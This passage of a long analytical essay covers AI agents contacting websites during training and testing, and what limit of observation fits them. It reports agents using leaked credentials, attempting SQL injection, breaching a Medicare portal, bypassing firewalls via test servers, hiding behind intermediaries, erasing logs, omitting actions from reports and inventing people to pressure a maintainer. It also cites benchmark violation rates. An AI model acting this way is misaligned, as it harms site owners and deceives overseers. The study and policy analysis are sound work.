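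The other cases fit this pattern, though there is less evidence for them. The Canadian requests concerned one narrow historical topic. Australia's government said the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching public medical spending. An OpenAI spokeswoman said most of the activity the company had reviewed involved routine research, and that its models often use government websites as authoritative sources. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing a review of "our agents' use of internet access during training and evaluation".

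If the tasks were this ordinary, a filter that checked only the instructions would have blocked nothing. The first sign of trouble was in the requests the agents wrote later.

In November 2025, agents seem to have used urlquery only to look up theme-park figures and Thai government data. By March they were getting around access limits, and by May and June they were probing websites for flaws. Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this behavior over one or more training runs. This is plausible because training that rewards only the right answer also rewards whatever the agent did to get it.

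The researchers say their evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. They are less confident that the November requests came from the same agents, and without those requests, the only evidence of a progression is a few months of records from one service. Newer models or harder questions could have produced the same pattern. OpenAI could test the explanation against its own training records.

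### A found password and some copied pages

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used Census Bureau data and two SEC websites in unexpected ways. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that one agent found login credentials exposed online and used them to get the Census data. Using the credentials was level 6 contact, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agent should not have done it. OpenAI said the data was neither classified nor sensitive, and the Commerce Department, which runs the Census Bureau, said it was publicly available.

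OpenAI said that none of the American incidents amounted to a breach, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. That is reasonable if a breach means exposing private data, but less convincing if it means entering with someone else's credentials. The German courts that convicted the programmer in the Modern Solution case would not have excused the login because the password was easy to find. The seriousness of the Census login also depends on the type of credentials. Many data services give a free access key to anyone who registers, and borrowing one is much less serious than using an employee's password.

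The SEC case stayed at level 4. Agents read and copied public information, and shared some of it on an online forum. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to the SEC's systems. OpenAI still judged parts of the agents' behaviour inappropriate. Reading the pages was unremarkable, so the problem was presumably what the agents did with them afterwards.

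### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach, which was level 7 contact, took place on 18 June, the day after the injection attempt on the Education Department and two days before the probes that Transluce found at the Australian health institute. The portal publishes statistics on matters such as spending. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises the email in which OpenAI explained that its model had submitted commands through the part of the portal that anyone can use to request reports, and that the server had executed them. The model needed no account or password.

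Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said the agent had accessed public and non-public files and written files to the internal server. He described the portal's contents as non-sensitive and said no personal information was believed to be involved. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The practical harm seems to have been slight, but the agent was only looking for spending figures, and this was the one case in which an agent is known to have changed something on a government server.

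Albanese said three other systems might be affected, including those of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Bot Mutiny reports that the model reached four Australian systems, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* counts three websites.

No one noticed the intrusion until OpenAI found it in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI waited nearly four more weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September and told Australia's signals intelligence agency on the 15th, but didn't ask OpenAI for details until the 22nd.

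OpenAI has said it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The Australian agency was also slow, though a message to a general inbox is a poor way to report a break-in. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised a task force in Australia to help prevent further attacks.

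### Whose agents they were

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were responsible for the Medicare, Census and SEC incidents. It also told the city of Chicago that its technology had taken public information from a municipal website.

Transluce also attributes the probes at Data USA and the Australian health institute to OpenAI. It links the probes to a large group of agents that edited a public wiki, DseWiki, between 24 May and 22 June. OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* reports that OpenAI's agents used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication, conduct that was in some respects closer to spam than to hacking.

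The evidence for the link is shared targets, tactics and timing. The timing is the most persuasive, because thousands of requests of one distinctive kind on urlquery collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. Two unrelated operators would be unlikely to stop together.

In the Education Department incident, the "oai" label is also some evidence of a link to OpenAI. Such a label is easy to fake, but it is hard to see why someone would have forged OpenAI's initials in June in the records of a Portuguese archive that nobody was investigating. OpenAI said in late September it was still looking into the incident.

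Nobody has established who ran the agents at the University of New Mexico or at Library and Archives Canada. Transluce says the Canadian requests resemble activity it has attributed to OpenAI, but it isn't confident that OpenAI was behind them. Business Standard's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that OpenAI was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. Suspicious activity involving the US Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also remains unattributed.

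Similar tactics are weak evidence of a common source, because other developers' models behave similarly. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a 14 October report from its volunteer blog on agents running public benchmarks. The agents used MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5, which come from two Chinese developers and xAI. They tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks meant to block bots. The investigators did not establish that any succeeded.

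Filling in a registration form is normally level 4 contact. Evading a bot check is harder to classify, since the agent may only be fetching a page that any human visitor could read, but the owner has barred automated visitors.

Two other October reports describe agents whose models and operators are unknown. Some searched five archives of historical newspapers through urlquery. Others used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Neither report's summary mentions an attempted break-in, so the reports are better evidence that agents improvise with other people's services than that they attack websites.

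After publishing its September findings, Transluce joined a pilot programme in which OpenAI gives outside researchers access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Taking part could make Transluce's later work better informed but less independent. Transluce released the data behind the September reports so that others can check its conclusions.

### What the public records leave out

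Transluce could see only the requests that urlquery and the archive had made public. Any requests that agents sent directly to a website, or through a different service, don't appear in this data. Users with a urlquery account can also make their requests private, and on 14 June agents created a disposable email address and tried to register an account. Cable and colleagues therefore can't rule out successful attacks that they didn't see.

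Transluce found only failed attempts in its data, but that same week, in the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent broke into a government server.

The researchers identified agents by their behaviour, so they may also have mistaken some requests from people or conventional scripts for agent activity. This is a bigger concern for the November records than for the later ones, which are more distinctive.

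The affected agencies mostly reported finding nothing wrong. The Education Department's review found no evidence of an effect on its website or databases. The SEC was not aware of unauthorised access to non-public information, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security saw no sign of a compromise. These replies are consistent with Transluce's finding that the attempts on the American and Canadian sites failed.

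The value of each agency's reply depends on how closely it looked. Services Australia didn't detect the intrusion into its portal until OpenAI told it. But an agency can check its logs properly if it has a date and a type of request, and Transluce gave the Education Department both before the department replied publicly. It is therefore reasonable to believe that this particular injection did no damage, though a general statement that an agency knows of no compromise is weaker evidence.

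OpenAI has far better records than anyone outside the company, but it has released them selectively. When METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Every incident in the table with a known date happened before that period. OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to a letter to members of Congress, but Representative Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had declined to describe or count them.

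The full number of cases may be much larger. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Inc. Russia, California also says that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, some of which exposed employees' personal data. These are claims in a lawsuit, and a loss of control in testing need not involve an outside website. If the claims are accurate, though, the public can examine only a minority of the cases, and perhaps not the most serious ones.

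### Inquiries and proposed laws

American politicians began asking for a complete list of incidents before the government cases became public. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent Altman a letter about what it called a more "sprawling and significant" effort by OpenAI's agents to evade safeguards than the company had disclosed. In the questions published by Capitol Releases, the senator asked OpenAI to describe, by 24 September, every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. OpenAI disclosed the Census and SEC incidents the day after that deadline.

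Australia has gone furthest towards new rules. On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies will have to disclose cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models, and that a new regulator will be able to test models and impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic, which currently decide for themselves whether to report breaches by their agents, had both told parliament they would welcome a duty to do so.

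The review made 18 recommendations. One proposes a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, it would cover a company that doesn't take reasonable measures to stop harmful activity by a model it develops. This would avoid the difficulty of applying existing computer crime laws to access that nobody intended. Companies that report incidents promptly would get some protection from penalties, which seems sensible because a developer is often the only party that knows an intrusion has happened.

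OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare breach itself, which Albanese called minor. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

OpenAI says it has tightened its monitoring since the breach. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that staff could now intervene immediately and stop training if models used the internet in ways they shouldn't, according to reporting quoted by Willison (2026). How well this works depends on how soon staff notice the misuse. In June, they would have needed to spot one agent's requests to a statistics portal among a very large number of ordinary searches.

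California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, seeking damages and an order to stop the conduct. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that may have entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành*. She had not yet decided whether to bring charges.

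## Which rule should mark the end of permitted observation?

An agent needs a test that it can apply before it sends a request, because afterwards the request has already arrived. Network operators, lawyers, ethicists and AI developers have defended at least six such tests, or something close to them:

1. The permission rule: an agent may contact a system only if the owner has agreed beforehand.
2. The visitor rule: an agent may ask only for what the owner has set out for any visitor, such as pages that links lead to and forms used as their labels suggest.
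3. The barrier rule: an agent may send any request that doesn't get past a technical barrier or try to.
4. The harm rule: an agent may do anything whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, counting everyone affected.
5. The purpose rule: an agent may do whatever serves a legitimate purpose of its user.
6. The task rule: an agent may make only the contact that its user's task plainly requires.

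### Who defends each rule

The operators who called internet-wide research unethical because nobody had consented to it were defending the permission rule. Their best argument is that the owner pays for the machine, bears the risk and usually knows best what would damage it. In its lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon defends a less strict rule, under which visitors may come until the owner tells them to stay away. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Perplexity didn't disclose when its agent was shopping for a human. Amazon's rule depends on such disclosure, since an owner can't turn away visitors it can't recognise.

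The visitor and barrier rules both draw heavily on the work of the American law professor Orin Kerr. *Norms of Computer Trespass* (Kerr, 2016) starts from the fact that trespass statutes, for both buildings and computers, barely define permission. People fill the gap with what Kerr calls trespass norms, which are shared attitudes about what counts as an uninvited entry into someone's private space. These norms depend on the kind of space, who enters it and how. Customers may walk into an unlocked flower shop on a weekday, but they may not climb through the window or enter the staff room. An unlocked door doesn't give anyone permission to enter a private house.

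People have had centuries to settle these norms for houses but only a few decades for computers. Kerr therefore thinks judges should choose the rules that would work best and let norms develop around them. He compares a website to a stall at a public fair, because a web server by default answers requests from anyone.

The visitor rule applies the shop's norms to the web. Kerr cites *Florida v. Jardines*, a 2013 case in which the US Supreme Court considered what a stranger may do on a front porch. Any visitor may walk up the path, knock, wait briefly and leave. The police had gone further by bringing a dog to sniff the door for drugs. The comparison works well for levels 4 and 5. Opening the library's home page is like knocking, and sending a strange file name to see how the server reacts is like bringing the dog. The best argument for the visitor rule is that most people already follow it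 without knowing the law.

Kerr prefers a more permissive version of the barrier rule. In his view, access is unauthorised only if it bypasses authentication, a check that the user has a right to the information. Using a stolen password bypasses it, as does an SQL injection, which he compares to entering through an open window. He regards most other obstacles as "speed bumps", including unpublished addresses, terms of use, cookies that count free articles and blocks on particular IP addresses. He puts CAPTCHAs in the same group but calls them a close case.

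The advantage of this rule is clarity. Kerr had earlier proposed banning the circumvention of any "code-based restriction", which he admits proved too vague. The Ninth Circuit later quoted his line about password gates in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, but some judges have preferred a broader barrier rule. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), Judge Charles Breyer considered an IP block a real barrier and a clear signal that the visitor was no longer welcome.

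Carsten Bormann took a position close to the harm rule when he told other network operators to look at outcomes, and the Menlo Report's principle of beneficence is similar. The best argument for the harm rule is that people mostly care about permission and barriers because they want to prevent harm. The rule would let a university find faulty certificates but forbid an otherwise ordinary request that crashes an old router.

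The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research relies heavily on the researcher's purpose, though it also requires researchers to avoid harm. A defender and an attacker can send identical packets, and most people would blame only the attacker.

OpenAI's requirement that its models stay within an agreed scope is closest to the task rule. Kerr describes a parallel Oregon case in which a man gave an employee his house key so that the employee could feed his pets while he was away. The employee used it to enter for another reason, and the court held that this was trespass. The best argument for the task rule is that an agent already knows its task, and contact beyond it gives the user nothing she asked for.

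### Eight cases

The table applies the six rules to one ordinary visit and seven harder cases. The user has an honest reason in each, so the differences come from what the agent does. The barrier column uses Kerr's version of the barrier rule.

| What the agent does | Permission | Visitor | Barrier | Harm | Purpose | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a library's home page to find its opening hours | Bans | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
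| Sends one SYN packet to every IPv4 address for a study of encryption | Bans | Allows | Allows | Probably allows | Allows | Allows |
| Looks up the library's server in Censys to learn who hosts it | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Has a checking service load a public page, because the developer's network limits keep the agent from loading it | Bans | Unclear | Allows | Probably allows | Allows | Unclear |
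| Counts upward through catalogue record numbers because the search page is broken | Bans | Bans | Allows | Probably allows | Allows | Unclear |
| Downloads free statistics with someone else's access key, found in public code | Bans | Bans | Bans | Probably allows | Allows | Bans |
| Takes a public file from a test server after a firewall blocks it on the main site | Bans | Bans | Allows | Probably allows | Allows | Unclear |
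| Checks a hospital's server for a known flaw in order to warn the hospital | Bans | Bans | Allows | Unclear | Allows | Allows |

The purpose rule allows everything in the table, partly because every user in it is honest. But the instructions behind the incidents of 2026, including the Medicare breach, were apparently honest too. Purpose is worth checking where an agent can, since a bad one can make even reading a stored record wrong, but knowing that a purpose is good isn't enough for an agent to decide when to stop.

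### One packet and one search

The permission rule is the only one that bans ordinary browsing. It would even ban emailing an owner to ask for permission, because the email would reach the owner's mail server before permission was given. Defenders of the rule could reply that publishing a website implies permission to read it. This is sensible, but it makes the permission rule the same as the visitor rule.

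The rule also has an odd result for scanning. It bans sending a SYN packet but allows someone to search the results in Censys, which sent its own packets without permission. The distinction has some basis, because searching Censys adds no traffic to the scanned systems. But if every scanner followed the rule, Censys would have almost no data to search.

The visitor rule can allow a single SYN packet because sending one is the closest thing on the internet to knocking on a door. This is less convincing for a private camera than for a web server, since the camera's owner never meant to serve the public. I wouldn't extend the comparison much beyond one packet, and *Jardines* doesn't settle how many strangers may knock in a day.

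Amazon's version, under which the owner must refuse first, handles both cases better. It permits browsing and fits the practice of letting owners opt out of scans. Kerr objects that an owner who publishes to the world can't exclude particular people merely by telling them to stay out, just as a newspaper can't forbid someone to read it. The comparison works for one human reader, but a newspaper loses nothing when another person reads a copy. Every request uses some of a server's resources, so an owner can consistently welcome people and turn away a thousand agents.

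### Counting upward through record numbers

Kerr would allow the agent to count through the library's records. He represented Auernheimer in the appeal, and he thinks the Third Circuit should have held that Auernheimer and Spitler's requests to AT&T were authorised, because AT&T had put the pages on the web without a password. He sees no workable line between easy-to-guess addresses and hard-to-guess ones, since a program can run through either kind.

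This is persuasive as a limit on prison sentences, but as advice to an agent it ignores the content of the replies, which the agent can see. A reply with the title of a library book is plainly meant for the public, while one with a stranger's email address probably isn't. An agent that counts upward could stop at the first record that doesn't seem meant for the public, but Spitler's program kept going.

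The visitor rule forbids the counting altogether. This is stricter than necessary for a library catalogue, but it stops the agent earlier. The odd state codes that agents tried on the US Education Department's site show how similar a guess and an attack can be. In the records that Cable and colleagues published, the agents asked for states 1 and 2 together, in several notations, and then for state "1 OR 1=1", a condition that is true of every record.

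Asking for two states together is a reasonable guess about how a site works. The barrier rule forbids only the last request, which is an SQL injection. By then, the agent has been guessing for most of a minute. An agent under the visitor rule would have used only the state codes that the site listed, then stopped.

### Keys and blocked files

The permission rule's general ban covers using the published key, and three other rules clearly ban it. Two others allow it, because using it may do little harm and the user's purpose is good. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes six disclosures by OpenAI about its models' actual behaviour, which included using leaked keys and getting around network limits.

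Kerr compares such a key to a house key found in the street. The finder has the key but not permission to use it, because no chain of authorisation leads back to the owner. For shared passwords, Kerr proposes an agency test, under which a second person may use an account only while acting on behalf of its holder. An AI agent could apply much the same test by asking who gave it the credential and for what. It may log in to renew a book if the student gave it her library password for that purpose, but not if it found the password in a file.

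There are exceptions, such as the demonstration keys that some statistics offices publish for everyone to use. An agent can usually tell a key in an office's own instructions from one in a stranger's code. Kerr mentions a similar puzzle, a site that requires a password and displays a notice that it is either "red" or "green", and suggests that owners avoid such cases by choosing better passwords.

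The test server is more troubling because the barrier rule allows it. When agents did this at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they exposed nothing private, but Help Net Security notes that they bypassed the site's controls against bots. On Kerr's view, the firewall was a speed bump. He would treat an IP block the same way, reasoning that people's addresses change when they restart a modem or go to work, so getting past a block needn't show bad intent.

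That reasoning doesn't fit the agents, because they went to the test server after the main site had refused them rather than coming across it in normal use. Breyer's broader rule would make the refusal binding and ban the download. The visitor rule bans it more simply, because organisations don't set up test servers for visitors.

### The harmless check

The check on the hospital's server is the hardest case for me, because the visitor rule forbids something that might prevent a disaster. The harm rule at least asks the right question. Take some invented figures. One server in 1,000 has the flaw, and a warning has a one in ten chance of preventing a loss of €50,000. The expected benefit of one check is:

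1/1,000 × 1/10 × €50,000 = €5

If a check brings a benefit of €5, and one check in 100,000 crashes an old machine and costs its owner €10,000, the expected harm is €0.10 and the check is well worth making. But the agent can't tell from the IP address whether the machine controls hospital equipment. If it does, and its failure costs €5 million, the expected harm is €50, ten times the benefit.

An agent applying the harm rule would also need to know how many other agents were checking the same server, and whether the hospital would read a warning. It might estimate these things badly, and the people who would be harmed by its mistake have no say in the estimate. The harm rule is more useful to a developer or an ethics board deciding in advance which kinds of check to permit than to an agent deciding on one request.

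The permission and purpose rules also depend on facts that an agent often can't check, such as who its user is. The visitor, barrier and task rules depend mostly on the page, the login screen and the instruction, which the agent can see, so they are easier to apply even when they lead to a worse decision.

The barrier rule has one gap of this kind, because an agent can't know beforehand whether an injection will work. If the rule forbade only successful entry, whether an agent broke it would depend on the quality of the target's software, so the version above also forbids attempts.

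The task rule is harder to apply than it looks because it depends heavily on the meaning of "plainly requires". An agent that can't find a number by ordinary means may conclude that its task requires extraordinary ones. The rule works better if "requires" covers only what a reasonable user would have expected when giving the instruction. A user who asked about school counsellors would have expected some searching and perhaps a few downloads. But the rule would still allow a break-in if the user asked for one, so it always needs a second rule to protect the system's owner.

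### Does an intermediary change responsibility?

Kerr writes, in his discussion of CAPTCHAs, that a request from a bot is still ultimately a request from a person, and that the person who used the software remains responsible for it. This also helps with intermediaries, since a checking service or a web archive is one more piece of software. If the agent chose the target and wrote the request, sending it through Arquivo.pt doesn't make the archive the attacker.

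By this test, therefore, an agent may send through an intermediary only what it could properly have sent itself. It may ask a translation service to load a public page, but it may not use an archive to deliver an injection attack. The test does not restrict Censys searches, because Censys collected its records before anyone searched for them.

The test isn't quite enough, because the intermediary also has an owner, who offered the service for some purpose. In the Thai case of March 2026, the agent finally "packed a custom program into a web address", as Cable and colleagues put it, and had urlquery process the result. It isn't obvious that urlquery, a service for checking suspicious links, offers this use to its visitors. The visitor rule therefore has to apply to both the intermediary and the site the agent reaches through it.

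Intermediaries can also do harm by hiding who sent a request. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes an investigation by Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, which found that OpenAI's agents had taken data from 55 websites between March and 20 September, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the FBI's crime data service. Most of the data was public, but the agents had also routed requests through third parties and tried to create accounts. The investigators found signs that the agents had tried to erase records of their activity.

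An owner who sees only an archive's address can't complain to the right company or block the right visitor. If she blocks the archive instead, she loses a service she may have wanted. People do have good reasons to use intermediaries, including privacy, and Kerr is right that there is nothing shameful about changing one's IP address. But an agent is at fault when it uses an intermediary to get around a limit that applies to it, whether the website's owner or the agent's own developer set that limit. In the table's case, the developer set the limit, so the agent should have reported that it couldn't reach the page.

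Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody chose the request. Kerr was considering someone who runs a ticket-buying program and knows roughly what it will do. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under American hacking law for what an autonomous agent does, and Alston & Bird (2026) observe that a human who knowingly did the same would be committing a crime. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents, according to EFF.

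A rule of conduct can assign responsibility before the courts do. During training and testing there is no customer, so responsibility falls on the developer. When a customer uses the agent, I'd hold her responsible for what she asked for or could have expected, and the developer for the rest, because only the developer can change how the agent behaves when a page fails to load. A relay operator bears less responsibility because it didn't write the requests, though it could cap how many it passes on or refuse obvious injections.

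### Should an agent face a stricter rule than a person?

Kerr would seem to apply the same rule to bots and people, since he treats a bot's request as a person's request. A stricter rule for AI agents would often achieve little, because the user can open the page by hand or write a short script. It could also give more power to large website owners. Perplexity, for example, claims that Amazon sued it to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day. Someone who can't easily use a mouse may depend on an agent for things that other people do themselves. Attackers will ignore any limit, so a stricter rule would mainly restrict honest users.

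These are good objections to treating every automated request as suspect, but several of Kerr's reasons for leniency are specific to people. He is writing about criminal law, which he calls a blunt and severe instrument, and he worries that fear of arrest would put people off using the web. An agent doesn't face arrest, and if it stops too early, its user waits a little longer or does without an answer.

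Kerr's argument about terms of use also depends on the reader being human. He cites a study in which only 1.4% of users read software licences in full, and admits that he doesn't read website terms himself. An agent can read such terms in seconds. Some terms are silly, like Kerr's imagined ban on left-handed opera lovers, but a sentence asking automated visitors to keep out of an archive is easy to find and obey. According to Transluce, agents in the 2026 incidents sometimes violated explicit usage policies.

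Many people also think that computer use can be unauthorised without being criminal. Kerr describes a survey in which Matthew Kugler asked 593 American adults about several hacking cases. One involved an employee who checked the weather on a work computer against company rules. On a scale from 1 (not authorised at all) to 6, respondents rated this 2.32 on average. Yet 60% thought the employee deserved no punishment, and another 32% thought he deserved nothing worse than a parking ticket. A developer can reasonably have its agents avoid such conduct even if it shouldn't be a crime.

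Scale also matters. A library will never notice if one student changes a record number out of curiosity, but a developer that lets its agent do the same whenever a search page fails has made that decision for every copy of the agent at once. A person who guesses knows she is guessing and can be asked about it, while the developer may not find out for months. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, note that the systems did these things largely without their makers knowing at the time.

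None of this applies to a researcher who writes a flaw check, tests it on her own machines and then has an agent send it to a list of servers she has chosen. She has done what a careful human scanner does, and the agent only sends the requests. So I'd apply the human rule to the kinds of request that a person has specified and understood, and a stricter rule to those the agent thinks of itself.

### Combining rules

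No single rule in the table gives a good answer in all eight cases, but some rules can make up for the failures of others. One plausible combination is the barrier rule, a limit on volume, and a duty to stop and ask when something blocks the agent.

The limit on volume deals with harm that involves no barrier. OpenAI has told dozens of organisations that its software may have bypassed their controls or hampered the availability of their services, among other effects, as Metz and colleagues report. The second of these can happen without a single improper request. In the earlier example of the overloaded library catalogue, 45 agents started every minute. With a limit of ten requests per site, the load would be:

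45 agents × 10 requests ÷ 60 seconds = 7.5 requests per second

The catalogue could handle that. But a limit on each agent doesn't help when a developer runs thousands of copies. If 10,000 agents try the same question and each sends ten requests, they send 100,000 in total. The developer has to limit the total number of requests its agents send to each website, including those that go through intermediaries. A scan of every address would easily stay within such a limit, because each machine receives one packet.

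The duty to stop and ask would have prevented the download from the test server. It would also cover the page that the agent couldn't reach because of the developer's network limits. But it isn't obvious whom the agent should ask. The user can't lift the institute's block, because the firewall isn't hers. She can download the file herself if the site admits human visitors, write to the institute, or decide that the number doesn't matter enough to pursue. If she tells the agent to find a way around the block, it should still refuse.

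An agent also has to distinguish a refusal from a fault. A login page, a CAPTCHA or a message that access is forbidden is a refusal. A page that times out is probably a fault, and trying again a minute later does no harm. But agents at the University of New Mexico and Data USA started probing after errors, so a duty that applies only after a refusal might not have stopped them.

This combination still allows the guessed state codes and the unrequested flaw check, as long as the agent sends only a few requests and nothing blocks them. Adding the visitor rule for steps the agent comes up with itself closes most of that gap. After an error, the agent could retry the same request or look for the data on another public page, but it couldn't send a different kind of request to see what happens. A person could still approve counting through the library's catalogue, and the agent would do it within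 the volume limit and stop if personal data appeared.

I think this is the best available combination, though it has a drawback. Suppose an agent looking up a hospital's visiting hours notices from a banner that the server runs software with a dangerous flaw. A volunteer who does this sort of work might send one harmless request to confirm the flaw and then telephone the hospital. The agent would instead have to tell its user that the version looks old, and she may not know what to do about it.

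## Can agents be held to such a limit?

Nobody has tested agents against the combination of rules proposed above. Three sets of results from 2026 are still useful, though each measured something slightly different from whether agents stay within the limits of observation.

### A written scope and no permitted way to succeed

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 web-security tasks that they could finish only by breaking the rules. In one task, the agent logs in to a helpdesk as an ordinary analyst and must find out whether that account can read a code in a restricted ticket. It can't, but an internal page lets the analyst take over the ticket and then read the code. One version of the instructions allows any method. The other tells the agent not to change who owns a ticket, so it should try to open the ticket and report that it couldn't.

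An agent cannot get the code without taking a forbidden step, so any agent that submits it under the restricted instructions has broken them. Submitted codes proved violations in 227 of 1,440 restricted runs. Claude Sonnet 5 then read the logs of the other runs and found 331 more.

| Model | Solved the task without restrictions | Violations proved by the result | All violations, including those found in logs |
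|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 39.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 24.4% |

Checking only the results would have missed those 331 runs. In 46 of them, the agent obtained the code through a forbidden step but never submitted it. In the other 285, it took a forbidden step but gained nothing from it, for instance because the server returned an error.

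The log reader reported too many violations. A human expert who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with only 36 of the 50 violations it had reported, and found none that it had missed. If the same proportion holds for all 331 reported violations, about 240 were real, and the overall violation rate falls from 39% to about 32%.

Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 and broke the rules less than half as often, so a more capable agent doesn't necessarily break more rules. Rewriting the scope as a formal document made no consistent difference.

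These agents were doing penetration tests, whose clients had already agreed to probes that the student's agent should never send to a library. The rates therefore measure whether an agent keeps to a written boundary, not whether it stays at level 4. Caldwell and colleagues also consider the rates an upper bound, because real tasks usually have a permitted solution. This is less reassuring for research agents, because several of the 2026 incidents began when the permitted route stopped working.

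### Ordinary errors

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had no security task. Users asked them, for example, to summarise a file or analyse the data at a web address, and the test software returned an ordinary error. Four of the seven errors were local, such as a missing file. The other three were a missing web page (error 404), a page with some of its content missing, and a refusal for sending too many requests (error 429).

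In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent took at least one action that the researchers' method rated medium or high severity. Across 406 successful runs without an error, the method flagged one such action. The agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports.

The 65% includes much behavior unrelated to websites, such as changing file permissions. The most relevant category is "web reconnaissance", searching websites, archives, code repositories or guessed addresses for a missing file. To test for it, the researchers copied the personal pages of ten AI researchers into the test environment and asked agents for data that returned a 404. They ran GPT-5 120 times in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Web reconnaissance of at least medium severity occurred in no runs with Claw Code, 18 with Codex, 49 with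 Magentic-One and 83 with HAL, or 31% of all runs.

The model and the task were the same each time, so the difference must come largely from the harness. This is encouraging, because a harness is much easier to change than a model. But Claw Code still weakened the security of its own connection in 37 of its 120 runs.

In one trial run, a GPT-5.2 agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it guessed other addresses and then read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One of these files contained a well-known AI safety test that included requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

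*Agent Meltdowns* is the best evidence so far about observation-level conduct, because the tasks and errors were so ordinary. But its web reconnaissance category is too broad to give a rate of improper contact, since it combines looking in a web archive, which can be level 1, with guessing addresses, which is level 5. Nobody had told the agents to stay within any limit, either. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, but there is little reason to expect newer models to do better without help, because in smaller tests of OpenAI's models, web reconnaissance increased with each generation up to GPT-5.4.

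### Live internet access at AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got its evidence by accident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in July in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

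In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

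AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some of the instructions also contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. But agents misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

The targets were real, so this result is hard to dismiss as play-acting, although AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed they were being tested. It is weak evidence about observation, because the agents were told to hack something, their filters were off, and the actions AISI counted were mostly attacks and deception. The result doesn't show how often an agent looking up a library's opening hours would guess a web address.

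### Checking each destination

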